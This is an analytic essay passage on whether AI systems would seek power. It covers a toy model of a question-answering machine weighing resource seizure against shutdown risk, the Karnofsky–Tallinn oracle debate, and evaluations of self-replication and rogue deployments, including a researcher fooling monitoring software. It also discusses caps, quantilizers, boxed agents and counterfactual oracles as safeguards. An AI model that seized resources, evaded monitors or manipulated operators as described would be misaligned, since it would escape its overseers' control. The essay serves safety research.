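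Patience also matters. An agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to prefer the room with more options, because with random rewards either room is equally likely to have the better entrance. Seeking power isn't always optimal, either. In another of their small worlds, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the move to the more powerful state is best for only a third of random reward functions.

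"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but doesn't prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. It also warns that real systems rarely learn optimal policies and often see only part of their surroundings, and that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

### Thorstad's and Gallow's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, so it doesn't show that an agent would disempower humanity, as the feared catastrophe requires. An agent whose goals are to help people, drink green tea or save the whales may also want to be in a good position to achieve them. He accepts that an agent determined to take over would resist shutdown, but this doesn't show that agents would be determined to take over.

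He then imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states (counting sheep, for example) that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there, so adding it would be an easy technical fix for the danger. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see those states as much the same, and so wouldn't care how many there were. But then the number of states outside shutdown shouldn't matter either, and the theorem depends on that number.

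Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he was lucky not to be one, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made the swap unlikely. Training might likewise make some goals much more probable than others. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already criticised the theorems for leaving designers out. The theorems show at most that designers need to use some judgement, and showing that good judgement would be hard takes a separate argument.

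In Turner's worlds, an agent cares only about which states it visits. Gallow's agent with random desires can care about the whole course of events, including its own actions. For instance, an agent that loves computing digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to fight anyone. Gallow proves that when desires can vary this much, a random agent is as likely to prefer one of any two options as the other.

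When there are more than two options, some biases do appear. Gallow finds biases towards certainty, towards keeping the agent's present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose an agent can take a prize today and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. Most of its possible plans begin with waiting, so a random agent will probably wait. But this isn't a bias towards survival. If an agent can either exit safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and every round it survives offers the same choice again, the bias favours roulette.

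Gallow adds that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". A person asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. Like Thorstad, he denies that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. An AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by hoarding resources first, because that would delay the milk. Delay also counts against the year-long seizure at 10% a day.

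### One stated goal

These objections are much weaker against the thought experiment, because it states the goal in advance, so shuffling the rewards is irrelevant. Most of the desires that Gallow adds are irrelevant too, because the machine's goal doesn't depend on how the answers come about. The machine would have reason to choose Dreamland only if it could score points there. More generally, Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that theorems about many goals show that an incentive is typical, but a claim about one goal needs its own derivation. He also concedes that knowing an incentive exists without knowing its size is not enough for a prediction.

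An older model fits the thought experiment better. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions and give an agent preferences about what happens in each. As Thorstad summarises the result, the agent doesn't mind draining resources from a region it is indifferent to, and it strictly prefers to do so if it expects to gain more by using them elsewhere. A machine that counts answers is indifferent to almost every region, except where what happens there affects the count. But whether it would prefer to drain those regions depends on the expected gain, and checking that requires the same break-even calculation, with its uncertain numbers.

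Tarsney reaches a compatible view. He thinks the convergence claim may predict little, because we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know its goals. In his view, it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Here we know the machine's goal, so it is much easier to tell which options give it more power, but its chance of gaining that much power depends on its abilities and the defences it faces.

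An AI could take useful resources without disempowering people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which can seek power without wiping out every competitor, partly because they may care a little about people elsewhere. An AI rewarded only with a point per answer has no such concern, so it would leave people in control only if taking control from them brought too few extra answers.

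In the toy model, if the machine steals enough computing power to answer a trillion questions a day, but its operators stay in charge and have an even chance each night of switching it off, it will run for two days on average and earn two trillion points. Attempting this theft has a higher expected score than ordinary operation if the chance of success is above 1 in 2,000, even though the operators lose control only of some computers for a couple of days. If the machine also removed the operators' ability to stop it, it would run for a million days on average. Without discounting, this is worth 500,000 times as much as the two-day theft, so it would be worth attempting at a far smaller chance of success. If future points are discounted by 10% a day, it is worth only about six times as much, even if it happens at once. If it takes a year, the two-day theft is worth more.

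## How capable would the system have to be?

In the toy model, the machine's chance of success was an arbitrary number. A real system's chance would depend on its abilities. The model also assumes that the system would think of seizing resources, but whether it would also depends on its abilities.

### What the plan takes

The system would need a model of the world that includes itself and the people around it. Without itself in the model, it couldn't predict that more processors would speed up its answers or that a shutdown would stop it from earning points. If the model left out people, the system might predict that taking a server would help, but not that the owner would notice the break-in and cut the power. It would still have a reason to take the server, but it would probably get caught.

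The system also has to look for plans that involve more than answering questions. Without this search, it would keep answering questions because it would never consider taking servers. Restricting it to text doesn't remove this ability, since a system that chooses its words for their effect on the reader can make plans that the reader carries out.

The ability to plan over long periods is different from patience, which is how much the system values later points. A system could value points in the year 3000 and still be unable to keep a plan going for a week. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, a 100-step plan works about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step plan works about 4 times in 100,000. A system that can't plan far ahead has reason to attempt only quick grabs, such as starting extra copies of itself on a computer it can already use.

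The system would also need means such as money, passwords, knowledge of software flaws, the ability to persuade people, and perhaps machines that act in the physical world. Without them, it would still have a reason to seize resources, but it would fail or never start. Unlike proving a theorem, seizing resources can get harder as the system tries, because opponents respond. For example, a company that finds an intruder changes its passwords.

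Finally, the system has to judge its chances of seizing resources successfully. If the break-even probability is one in a billion, it must distinguish a one-in-a-million chance, which is worth taking, from a one-in-a-trillion chance, which isn't. Nobody knows how to make estimates that precise about something that has never happened. A system that rounded both chances to zero would keep answering questions, while an overconfident one would try to seize resources too early, probably fail, and alert its operators.

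A planner would have to be extraordinarily capable to have a good chance of seizing resources, but contrary to a common reply to the thought experiment, a less capable one might also try. The 1,000-step plan works only 4 times in 100,000, but that is still more than 40,000 times the break-even probability. A mediocre planner with the point-per-answer objective could therefore have reason to attempt it, unless it expected more points from asking for resources or from waiting until its chances improved.

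### Karnofsky's program

The 2011 exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn was mainly about the search for plans beyond the answer channel. On 18 May, Karnofsky wrote a few lines of code to describe his Google Maps-like adviser, which scores possible actions and reports the best one without carrying it out. The program uses fixed data and a fixed list of actions, and it displays the predicted consequences of its choice for the user to inspect. Only the prediction step would have to exceed the abilities of existing people and computers, and Karnofsky asked Tallinn which step worried him.

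This program could have an excellent model of the world and compare a vast number of plans, but it makes those plans for its user. If someone asked it how to get as many questions answered as possible, it might well display a plan for breaking into a data centre. That would be dangerous advice, and Karnofsky agreed that a greedy or malicious user could do great harm with such a program. But nothing in the code carries out the plan. The code also doesn't score different ways of running its own calculation, so it never compares "finish this prediction" with "get more processors first".

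The day before, Tallinn had proposed a test for anyone who thought they had designed a safe oracle. They should consider what it would do with a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP or whether a given program ever halts. P equals NP if computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine whether every program halts, so an oracle asked about halting might calculate for ever. Tallinn thought that the oracle "obviously prefers a future where that question is answered", that it must have powerful parts working towards that future, and that it might know physics better than its designers. He wanted the designers to explain what would guarantee that the calculation had no harmful side effects.

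Karnofsky at first replied only that this was a reasonable question for someone who worried that their oracle was unsafe. On 22 June, after Tallinn complained that the prediction step had become "a rug" for hiding every potential problem, Karnofsky wrote that a computer must be able to estimate what actions would lead to without performing them in order to compare them. People do this all the time, and he saw the prediction step as the same kind of calculation on better hardware.

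This addresses the fear that a program might do harm just by considering harmful actions, since imagining a robbery isn't committing one. But Tallinn asked about the computers that the calculation itself might use. A mathematician stuck on a problem may apply for time on a bigger machine because she wants the result. Karnofsky's program has no such goal unless somebody builds it in, and Tallinn assumes the goal is there when he says "obviously". If a question were too hard, the program as written would just keep running.

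### Too weak, or an oracle in disguise?

On 26 May, Tallinn argued that the adviser was either too weak in some crucial respect to be dangerous or "an oracle in disguise". An adviser that couldn't improve its own prediction method sounded to him like the weak kind. He added that a system worse than people at programming couldn't predict what individual programmers would do, so it would also be bad at predicting people.

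Karnofsky disagreed. He argued that people can't predict exactly what an insect will do, despite being much cleverer, so failing to predict individual people needn't be a sign of low intelligence. He also thought evolution's long trial and error might have made the human method of prediction hard to beat. Tallinn replied that evolution had worked with poor materials and had selected for the survival of genes, not for good thinking, so the first general AI would probably find easy improvements. Karnofsky ended by giving each possibility a substantial probability. He added that even if the adviser could rewrite itself, its owner might be afraid to let it, and could instead ask it directly for weapons or other inventions while still at least a week ahead of any rival.

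On 21 June, Tallinn stipulated that the system could do every intellectual task better than the best human teams, including programming itself. He argued that it would then clearly identify reprogramming itself as an option. Karnofsky answered that it could suggest this but not execute it. Karnofsky has the better argument here, because the stipulation covers how well the system thinks but not what happens to its output, and a program that writes better code than any team could still only print it on a screen.

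Tallinn's stronger point was that changing this would take very little. His outer program, which he called a "master", might repeatedly query the adviser about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send it. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably turn the adviser into an agent, but he wasn't sure that sending data could achieve as much as a well-funded person with a body could.

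### At what point would Watson become dangerous?

A sceptic in the 2012 forum discussion used IBM's Watson to raise the same doubt. Watson, a question-answering computer, had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the year before. The sceptic imagined telling IBM that if its engineers kept improving Watson, it would at some point hypnotise them or slip hidden instructions to tiny robots. The engineers, the sceptic wrote, would ask whether this would happen once Watson had access to the internet, could alter its own search algorithms, controlled a firewall to keep out hackers, or ran the local alarm system.

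None of those changes would be enough. Internet access and control of a firewall would have given Watson more ways to act, and a better search algorithm would have given it better answers. But it would still have had no routine that compared possible futures by how many questions it would answer in each and chose its actions accordingly. The danger begins when somebody adds, or training produces, a planner that considers how the system's own actions would affect the world. Watson could therefore have become far more accurate without becoming any more likely to seize resources, which is a substantial concession to the sceptic.

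The concession is less reassuring now than it was in 2012, because developers have since added such planners. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication in language models, tests models connected to tools rather than bare chat models, on the grounds that tools let them plan and act. A language model in a loop that runs the code it writes and feeds back the results is much like Karnofsky's adviser with Tallinn's master program attached, but it works on the user's task rather than on a lifetime count of answers.

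The forum's sceptics also argued that predicting how readers will react to an answer takes a lot of computing power, so a system built for technical problems would do worse than a rival that spent the same power on the problem itself. This argument is persuasive for chess or circuit design, but not for a system that people also ask about politics, markets and each other, because such a system has to model people to answer.

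### Can a pure predictor prefer one future to another?

Several participants thought that a pure predictor would be safe however capable it was. It works out how likely each future is, then reports the likeliest or summarises the range. Its own answer and people's reactions may be among the things it predicts, but it has no utility function that makes some futures better than others. One participant explained this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which weighs futures by both their probability and their usefulness. Take out the usefulness and only the forecast remains:

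planner: choose the action with the highest total of (probability × utility)

predictor: report the probabilities

The counter-reply concerns predictions that affect their own truth. Suppose someone asks an oracle whether humanity will survive the year 2100. If it answers yes, people stop trying to prevent disasters, and one of them kills everybody. If it answers no, people try harder and survive. Each answer makes itself false, so an oracle that keeps revising its draft to account for the draft's effects will switch between yes and no forever. It could avoid this by searching for an answer that would still be true after people heard it. The participant who raised this case argued that such a search amounts to a preference for futures that allow a consistent report.

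Forecasting probabilities can remove the problem in this example. If confidence makes people careless, the chance of survival might be 0.9 minus 0.6 times the chance the oracle announces. Announcing 50% would then make the real chance 60%, and announcing 60% would make it 54%. If the oracle keeps revising its forecast to match the resulting chance, the forecast gradually settles at 56.25%. This is the only forecast that is still correct after people hear it, so the oracle can't choose among several correct ones.

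The bank in the earlier example is a harder case because either forecast would tend to come true. Suppose predicting failure makes failure 99% likely, and predicting survival makes survival 80% likely. If the designers grade forecasts by squared error, a correct forecast of probability p has an expected error of p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for predicting failure and 0.16 for predicting survival. An oracle that chooses its forecast to minimise expected error will therefore predict failure and ruin the bank. An oracle that starts from a standard draft and corrects it until it stops changing may also ruin the bank, but only if the draft happens to lead to that forecast. The lower error doesn't affect which forecast it reaches.

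So the defenders of pure prediction are right only about designs that don't choose answers for their effect on the score. Even an oracle that does choose answers this way has no incentive to seek a second question, although it does have an incentive to make one bank fail.

### What systems can do in late 2026

Carrying out long tasks is the best measured of the abilities that the argument assumes. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, measures it with a time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human experts' time, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March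 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow tenfold a year and pass 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's work, in just under two years.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if the pace holds, an error of that size would shift the 2,000-hour date by only about four months.

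Software is a favourable case, however. In January, METR (2026) warned that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and one model at the time had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee. Models also do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

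Results from inside OpenAI are also mixed. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much agents help with its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). These results are compatible with a 27-hour horizon because METR measured that horizon on tasks with checkable answers, while everyday research often has no quick test of success. A plan to seize computers would be more like everyday research, since the first sign of a mistake might be that the system is shut down.

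Agents can also work together in very large groups. In September 2026, about 10,000 of them solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started and sent 2.7 million messages. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The staff suggested different versions of the problem to different groups and passed useful findings between them.

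OpenAI had started by setting agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, including P versus NP, so it had in effect given Tallinn's test question to a very capable system. P versus NP remained open, and when Navier–Stokes began to look more promising, the staff, not the system, moved agents over from the other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, in isolation and under monitoring. These safeguards were outside the system, so we can't tell from this episode what the calculation would have led the system to do without them.

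### Renting servers and keeping them

Other tests measure resource acquisition directly. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, which tests the abilities a model would need to spread without human help: obtaining resources, copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing itself on other computers and staying there. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives results for seven models from 2025. A model passed a task if at least one of ten attempts worked. The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine groups when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

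The models were good at renting suitable computers and making cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at financial companies' identity checks. Models can now complete so much longer software tasks that these scores are best treated as a minimum for current systems. The scores may still overstate the models' ability to replicate themselves, since *SOCK* notes that experiments on self-replication often leave out persistence and the need to pay for computing power.

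METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines stronger models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It considers whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. The motive was mostly a readiness to overstep limits to finish hard tasks, and METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme measures to pursue long-term power.

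According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take experts weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. They couldn't have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a priority.

Some of the defences were also weak. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been reading the researcher's notes. This mattered because the most capable models of the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following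 months.

### From a long task to a contest

A system that can do a year's work may still have little chance of defeating people who are trying to stop it. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that METR's chart covers programming and AI research and doesn't measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. One large difference is that a system can keep attempting a proof until it succeeds, while repeated failed break-ins alert the target.

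Suppose a plan has ten stages and each attempt at a stage has an even chance of succeeding. If the system can try each stage up to ten times, the whole plan works about 99% of the time. If a single failure ends the plan, it works about once in 1,000. The system is equally skilled in both cases, so one that scores well on tasks that allow retries could still be very unlikely to seize resources when it can't retry. The people opposing the system would also have the power stations, the chip factories and their own AI systems, and the system would have to keep whatever it took for long enough to answer more questions with it.

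A one-in-1,000 chance of winning is still far above a break-even probability of one in a billion. A machine that maximized only its count might therefore enter a contest it would almost certainly lose, unless it could do better by waiting to become stronger. But the progress that METR measures comes largely from new models replacing old ones. If the new model's answers didn't count towards the old model's score, waiting for that progress wouldn't raise the score, and the old model would have a reason to act while it was still likely to lose.

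## Would a cap, a deadline or a narrower goal remove the danger?

The machine in the toy model would try to seize resources even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, because success could earn it a billion times as many points as ordinary operation. Designers could try to prevent this by capping the score, stopping the count at a deadline, limiting the actions the system considers, or subtracting points for disturbing the world.

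### A cap of 1,000 answers

Suppose the machine gets one point if it answers 1,000 questions and nothing otherwise. The objective is bounded because the score can't rise above one. At a million questions a day, the job takes less than a minute and a half. Suppose too that the machine has a 99.9% chance of finishing through ordinary operation, and that power cuts and similar accidents account for the remaining 0.1%. If trying to seize resources and failing gets the machine switched off before it finishes, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99.9%.

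The cap therefore raises the break-even probability almost a billionfold. A ten-stage plan that fails if any stage fails is then worth trying only if each stage works more than 99.99% of the time, so a mediocre planner that judged its chances correctly would answer the questions instead.

Some incentive to seize resources remains, however. If the machine has a way of taking servers that works 99.95% of the time, using it raises the expected score from 0.999 to 0.9995, and a maximiser chooses the option with the higher expected score however small the difference. Some unauthorised acts also carry very little risk. Suppose the machine could copy itself onto a spare computer, and operators who noticed would only delete the copy. The copy would protect the machine against a power cut, and a failed attempt would leave it no worse off, so trying is worthwhile at any chance of success.

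The high threshold also depends on the task being easy. Minsky's AI, whose goal was to settle the Riemann hypothesis, already had a cap of one answer. If it had a 1% chance of finding a proof by ordinary means, and control of the planet's computers would make a proof certain, trying to seize them would be the better option as long as the attempt had more than a 1% chance of success.

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) explains the remaining incentive with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research group, imagines the broom running a program that maximises its expected score for a full cauldron. The broom doesn't get a point per bucket, so the score itself gives it no reason to overfill the cauldron.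 But if the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to become a little surer, for example by fetching more water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares adds that a system with a modest overall goal may contain parts with open-ended goals, such as a routine that optimises memory use.

Bostrom's example is an AI that wants to make exactly ten paperclips. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of his book, once the AI has apparently made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping.

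Finishing the job also removes the deterrent against seizing resources. A failed seizure before the machine has answered 1,000 questions would lose it nearly a whole point, but switching it off afterwards can't undo the answers. If there is still a 0.001 chance that it miscounted, stealing servers to recheck and make up any shortfall can only raise its expected score, so the break-even probability falls to zero. The machine would probably start with harmless checks, such as answering another hundred questions, but a maximiser with nothing else to do would turn to more extreme ones when these stopped helping.

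This argument assumes that the machine loses nothing by checking. If it lost a millionth of a point for each extra hour of computing, including time on stolen computers, it would stop once another hour of checking raised its chance of success by less than a millionth.

A fresh quota each day caps the rate of scoring but not the total, so the machine could still gain by seizing resources, even though it would always have something to lose. Suppose it gets a point for every day on which it answers 1,000 questions. More processors are then almost useless to it, but it still benefits from more days of operation. With the nightly shutdown risks assumed earlier, ordinary operation is worth about 1,000 points and a secure future about a million, so the break-even probability of success is about 1 in 1,000.

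### Accepting any good-enough action

People rarely behave like the broom, partly because they stop looking for a better option once they find one that is good enough. Decision theorists call this satisficing. A satisficing machine that accepts any plan with at least a 0.99 chance of success would accept ordinary answering, which has a 0.999 chance, and wouldn't need to look for anything better.

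A rule that accepts any good-enough plan doesn't determine which one the program picks. A plan to seize resources that works 99.5% of the time also passes, so whether the program picks that or answers questions depends on how it breaks ties. A program that considers ordinary plans first will answer questions. If it considers plans in random order, its safety depends on what share of the acceptable plans are extreme.

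Another weakness of a threshold on the expected score is that it allows gambles that will almost certainly fail, as a commenter on the 2011 forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* pointed out. Suppose a machine accepts any plan with an expected output of at least nine paperclips. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected output of ten, so the machine could accept it. A maximiser whose score stops at nine would reject that gamble and make nine paperclips. Similarly, a machine that accepts any plan with at least 1,000 expected answers could take a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁸ answers, because the expected number is a trillion.

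Stuart Armstrong argues in the post that a satisficer able to change its own code can easily meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser never does worse than a satisficer by the same utility function, and rewriting a few lines of code may be simpler than working out a complicated strategy.

Another commenter gave the example of Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she can turn them down to get ten. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected prize would be 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and expect nine, so she has to become a maximiser to reach her target.

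Sally's case is contrived, and it works only because her ordinary behaviour falls short of her target. If answering questions normally is good enough, a satisficer doesn't need to rewrite itself, though nothing rules it out. The post's title therefore overstates the argument. A more practical worry in the comments is that a satisficer might build a maximising helper. For example, a machine asked for 1,000 answers could write a program that answers as many questions as possible, and the program would keep running after the machine had reached its target and stopped.

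### Choosing at random from ordinary actions

A quantilizer chooses at random among good-enough actions drawn from ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea, which the researcher Jessica Taylor developed. It illustrates what can go wrong with a maximiser by describing a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

The designers start with a range of ordinary actions, such as the ways human operators have handled the same job, and give each a probability. The system ranks these actions by expected score and keeps the best fraction, *q*. It then picks one at random, with these probabilities:

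chance of choosing an action = its ordinary probability / q, if it is in the best fraction; otherwise zero

Under a capped objective, many actions would earn the full point, so ties would be common. When actions tie at the boundary, the version in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* splits the remaining probability among them in proportion to their ordinary probabilities.

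If one in a billion ordinary actions seizes resources and would earn the highest score, a maximiser will choose it every time, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the best 1% of ordinary actions will choose it at most once in ten million times. In general, a quantilizer that picks from the best fraction q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what ordinary behaviour would cause. *When to use quantilization* describes Taylor's proof that, for any given limit on how much likelier an action may become, no other rule achieves a higher expected score.

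*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares using a quantilizer to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also points out that someone has to supply a trustworthy range of actions and decide how much risk to accept. Designers can keep improving performance by accepting more risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers.

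The guarantee also weakens with repetition. At a million choices a day, a one-in-ten-million risk per choice amounts to about one seizure every ten days. If the system quantilizes each step of a ten-step plan separately, every step can become 100 times as likely, so the whole plan can become 10²⁰ times as likely. Choosing among whole plans avoids this compounding, but the designers then need a record of the whole plans people ordinarily carry out, which is much harder to collect than a record of single steps.

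### Counting only one episode

A deadline sets no cap on the score, and it rules out only plans that would finish after it. Suppose the machine gets a point for every answer in the next hour and none after that. A seizure of resources that takes a day would be useless. One that takes a minute would leave 59 minutes to answer questions at a rate of a trillion a day, and it would be worth trying if its chance of success were at least about one in a million.

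Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to rule out the quick plans too by putting the system in a sealed room. Their design, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in the room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between zero and one. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

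BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world only after every reward that matters to its choices is fixed. Controlling the outside world would therefore add nothing to its score, even if BoMAI knew exactly how to do it. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence. BoMAI could still have reason to seek power inside the room, where the person who enters its rewards sits.

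BoMAI is meant to be highly capable as well as safe. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and BoMAI learns from the results. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that BoMAI's starting hypotheses include a true description of the world, which in practice requires an enormous number of hypotheses. Nobody could run such a program, and they offer it as a guide for designs that people could run.

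A subtler problem with the safety proof is that BoMAI has to learn for itself that outside events can't affect its reward. Suppose it considers one hypothesis in which its reward is whatever the operator enters, and another in which its reward is whatever a certain memory cell in the computer contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both hypotheses fit all of BoMAI's experience. Under the memory-cell hypothesis, BoMAI has reason to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that later alters the cell.

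Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising hypotheses that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room should need more memory, so the penalty should favour the harmless one. This assumes that the dangerous hypotheses always need more memory, and the evidence for that is slight. Among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those in larger environments used more memory. If the assumption holds, the chance that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless hypotheses approaches one as the penalty gets more severe. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, so it gives no assurance about the early episodes. It also requires that no information escapes from the room and that nobody tampers with the computer.

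BoMAI also has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this failure dangerous, so they think operators can safely adjust the system until it works. For instance, the operators could ask in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier proposal. This is reasonable when a bad answer only wastes time, but less reassuring when the answer is a design for a chemical plant and the fault appears after people have built it.

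### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

The operator has to judge BoMAI's answers before leaving the room, so BoMAI is better suited to proofs than to forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast about whether a bank will fail until the bank has failed or survived, and by then people may have read the forecast and acted on it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

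With some small probability, say 1%, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic judge waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for its accuracy. In the other 99% of cases the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer:

reward = accuracy score if nobody reads the answer; zero if somebody does

The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, whatever it writes. Its choice therefore depends only on the cases where nobody reads the answer, and in those cases the answer can't affect the bank. If the bank has a 20% chance of failing when no forecast is published, the oracle does best by reporting 20%. It would gain nothing from causing a failure or from persuading a reader to let it out. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with a diagram of causes and effects. The actual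 state of the world no longer influences the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to steer it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody read its forecast. If people did read it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, so a company with a fixed profit of 6 and a forecast of 6 made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but stayed well above zero on those people read, because it was predicting what each company would make if nobody read the forecast.

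For some purposes, it is right to predict what would happen if no one acted on the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want a warning that proves false because they acted on it. In a forecast of next year's profits, leaving out the effects of acting on the prediction is a defect.

The method also limits what people can ask. The automatic judge has to be able to score the answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. The judge also has to be safe from manipulation. The operators mustn't respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers go unread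 only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so the operators don't have to discard real answers.

### Limiting what the system can choose

A narrow goal doesn't by itself limit the means of reaching it. In *The Friendly AI Game*, an online discussion, people proposed goals for a very capable AI and others worked out how each could end badly. The game grew out of a suggestion for an AI that cares only about one small area of the Earth. Such an AI would probably turn the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area. Someone also proposed an oracle that wants only to answer yes-or-no questions correctly. When asked whether the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, this oracle converts the solar system into computers to find out.

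A chess program avoids this danger because it can choose only among legal moves, and it can still play far better than any person. Soares mentions similarly confining more general systems to approved subjects, which would not include whether anyone will switch them off.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a low-bandwidth oracle that can only choose its answers from a list its designers believe to be safe, such as "yes" and "no", or the names of companies on a stock exchange. People read these answers, so it is still a bad idea to ask questions whose answers can be self-fulfilling.

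The oracle must also care only about its current answer, or it could spread a dangerous message over several harmless ones. Suppose the designers are confident that all 32 possible five-bit messages are safe. If they ask two oracles for half of a ten-bit answer each, the halves can combine into 1,024 messages, and nobody has established that all of these are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first oracle's half before running the second.

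Decision theory doesn't rule out such restrictions. A common argument for pessimism is that a useful AI must choose consistently, that consistent choice amounts to maximising some utility function, and that maximisers try to take everything. The last step doesn't follow, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows a utility function to depend on anything, including the system's own actions.

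Suppose one program trades shares, and a second program predicts what the first would do. The second gets one point for copying the trade if it is legal, or for doing nothing if it is illegal. The second program maximises a valid utility function, and it makes as much money as the first whenever the most profitable trade is legal.

The points must not add up over the program's life, though, because the program could then break one rule today, lose one point, and use the proceeds to keep running and collect a million points for lawful trades. To prevent this, either each choice has to be scored separately, or the penalty for a single breach has to exceed all the points the program could collect later.

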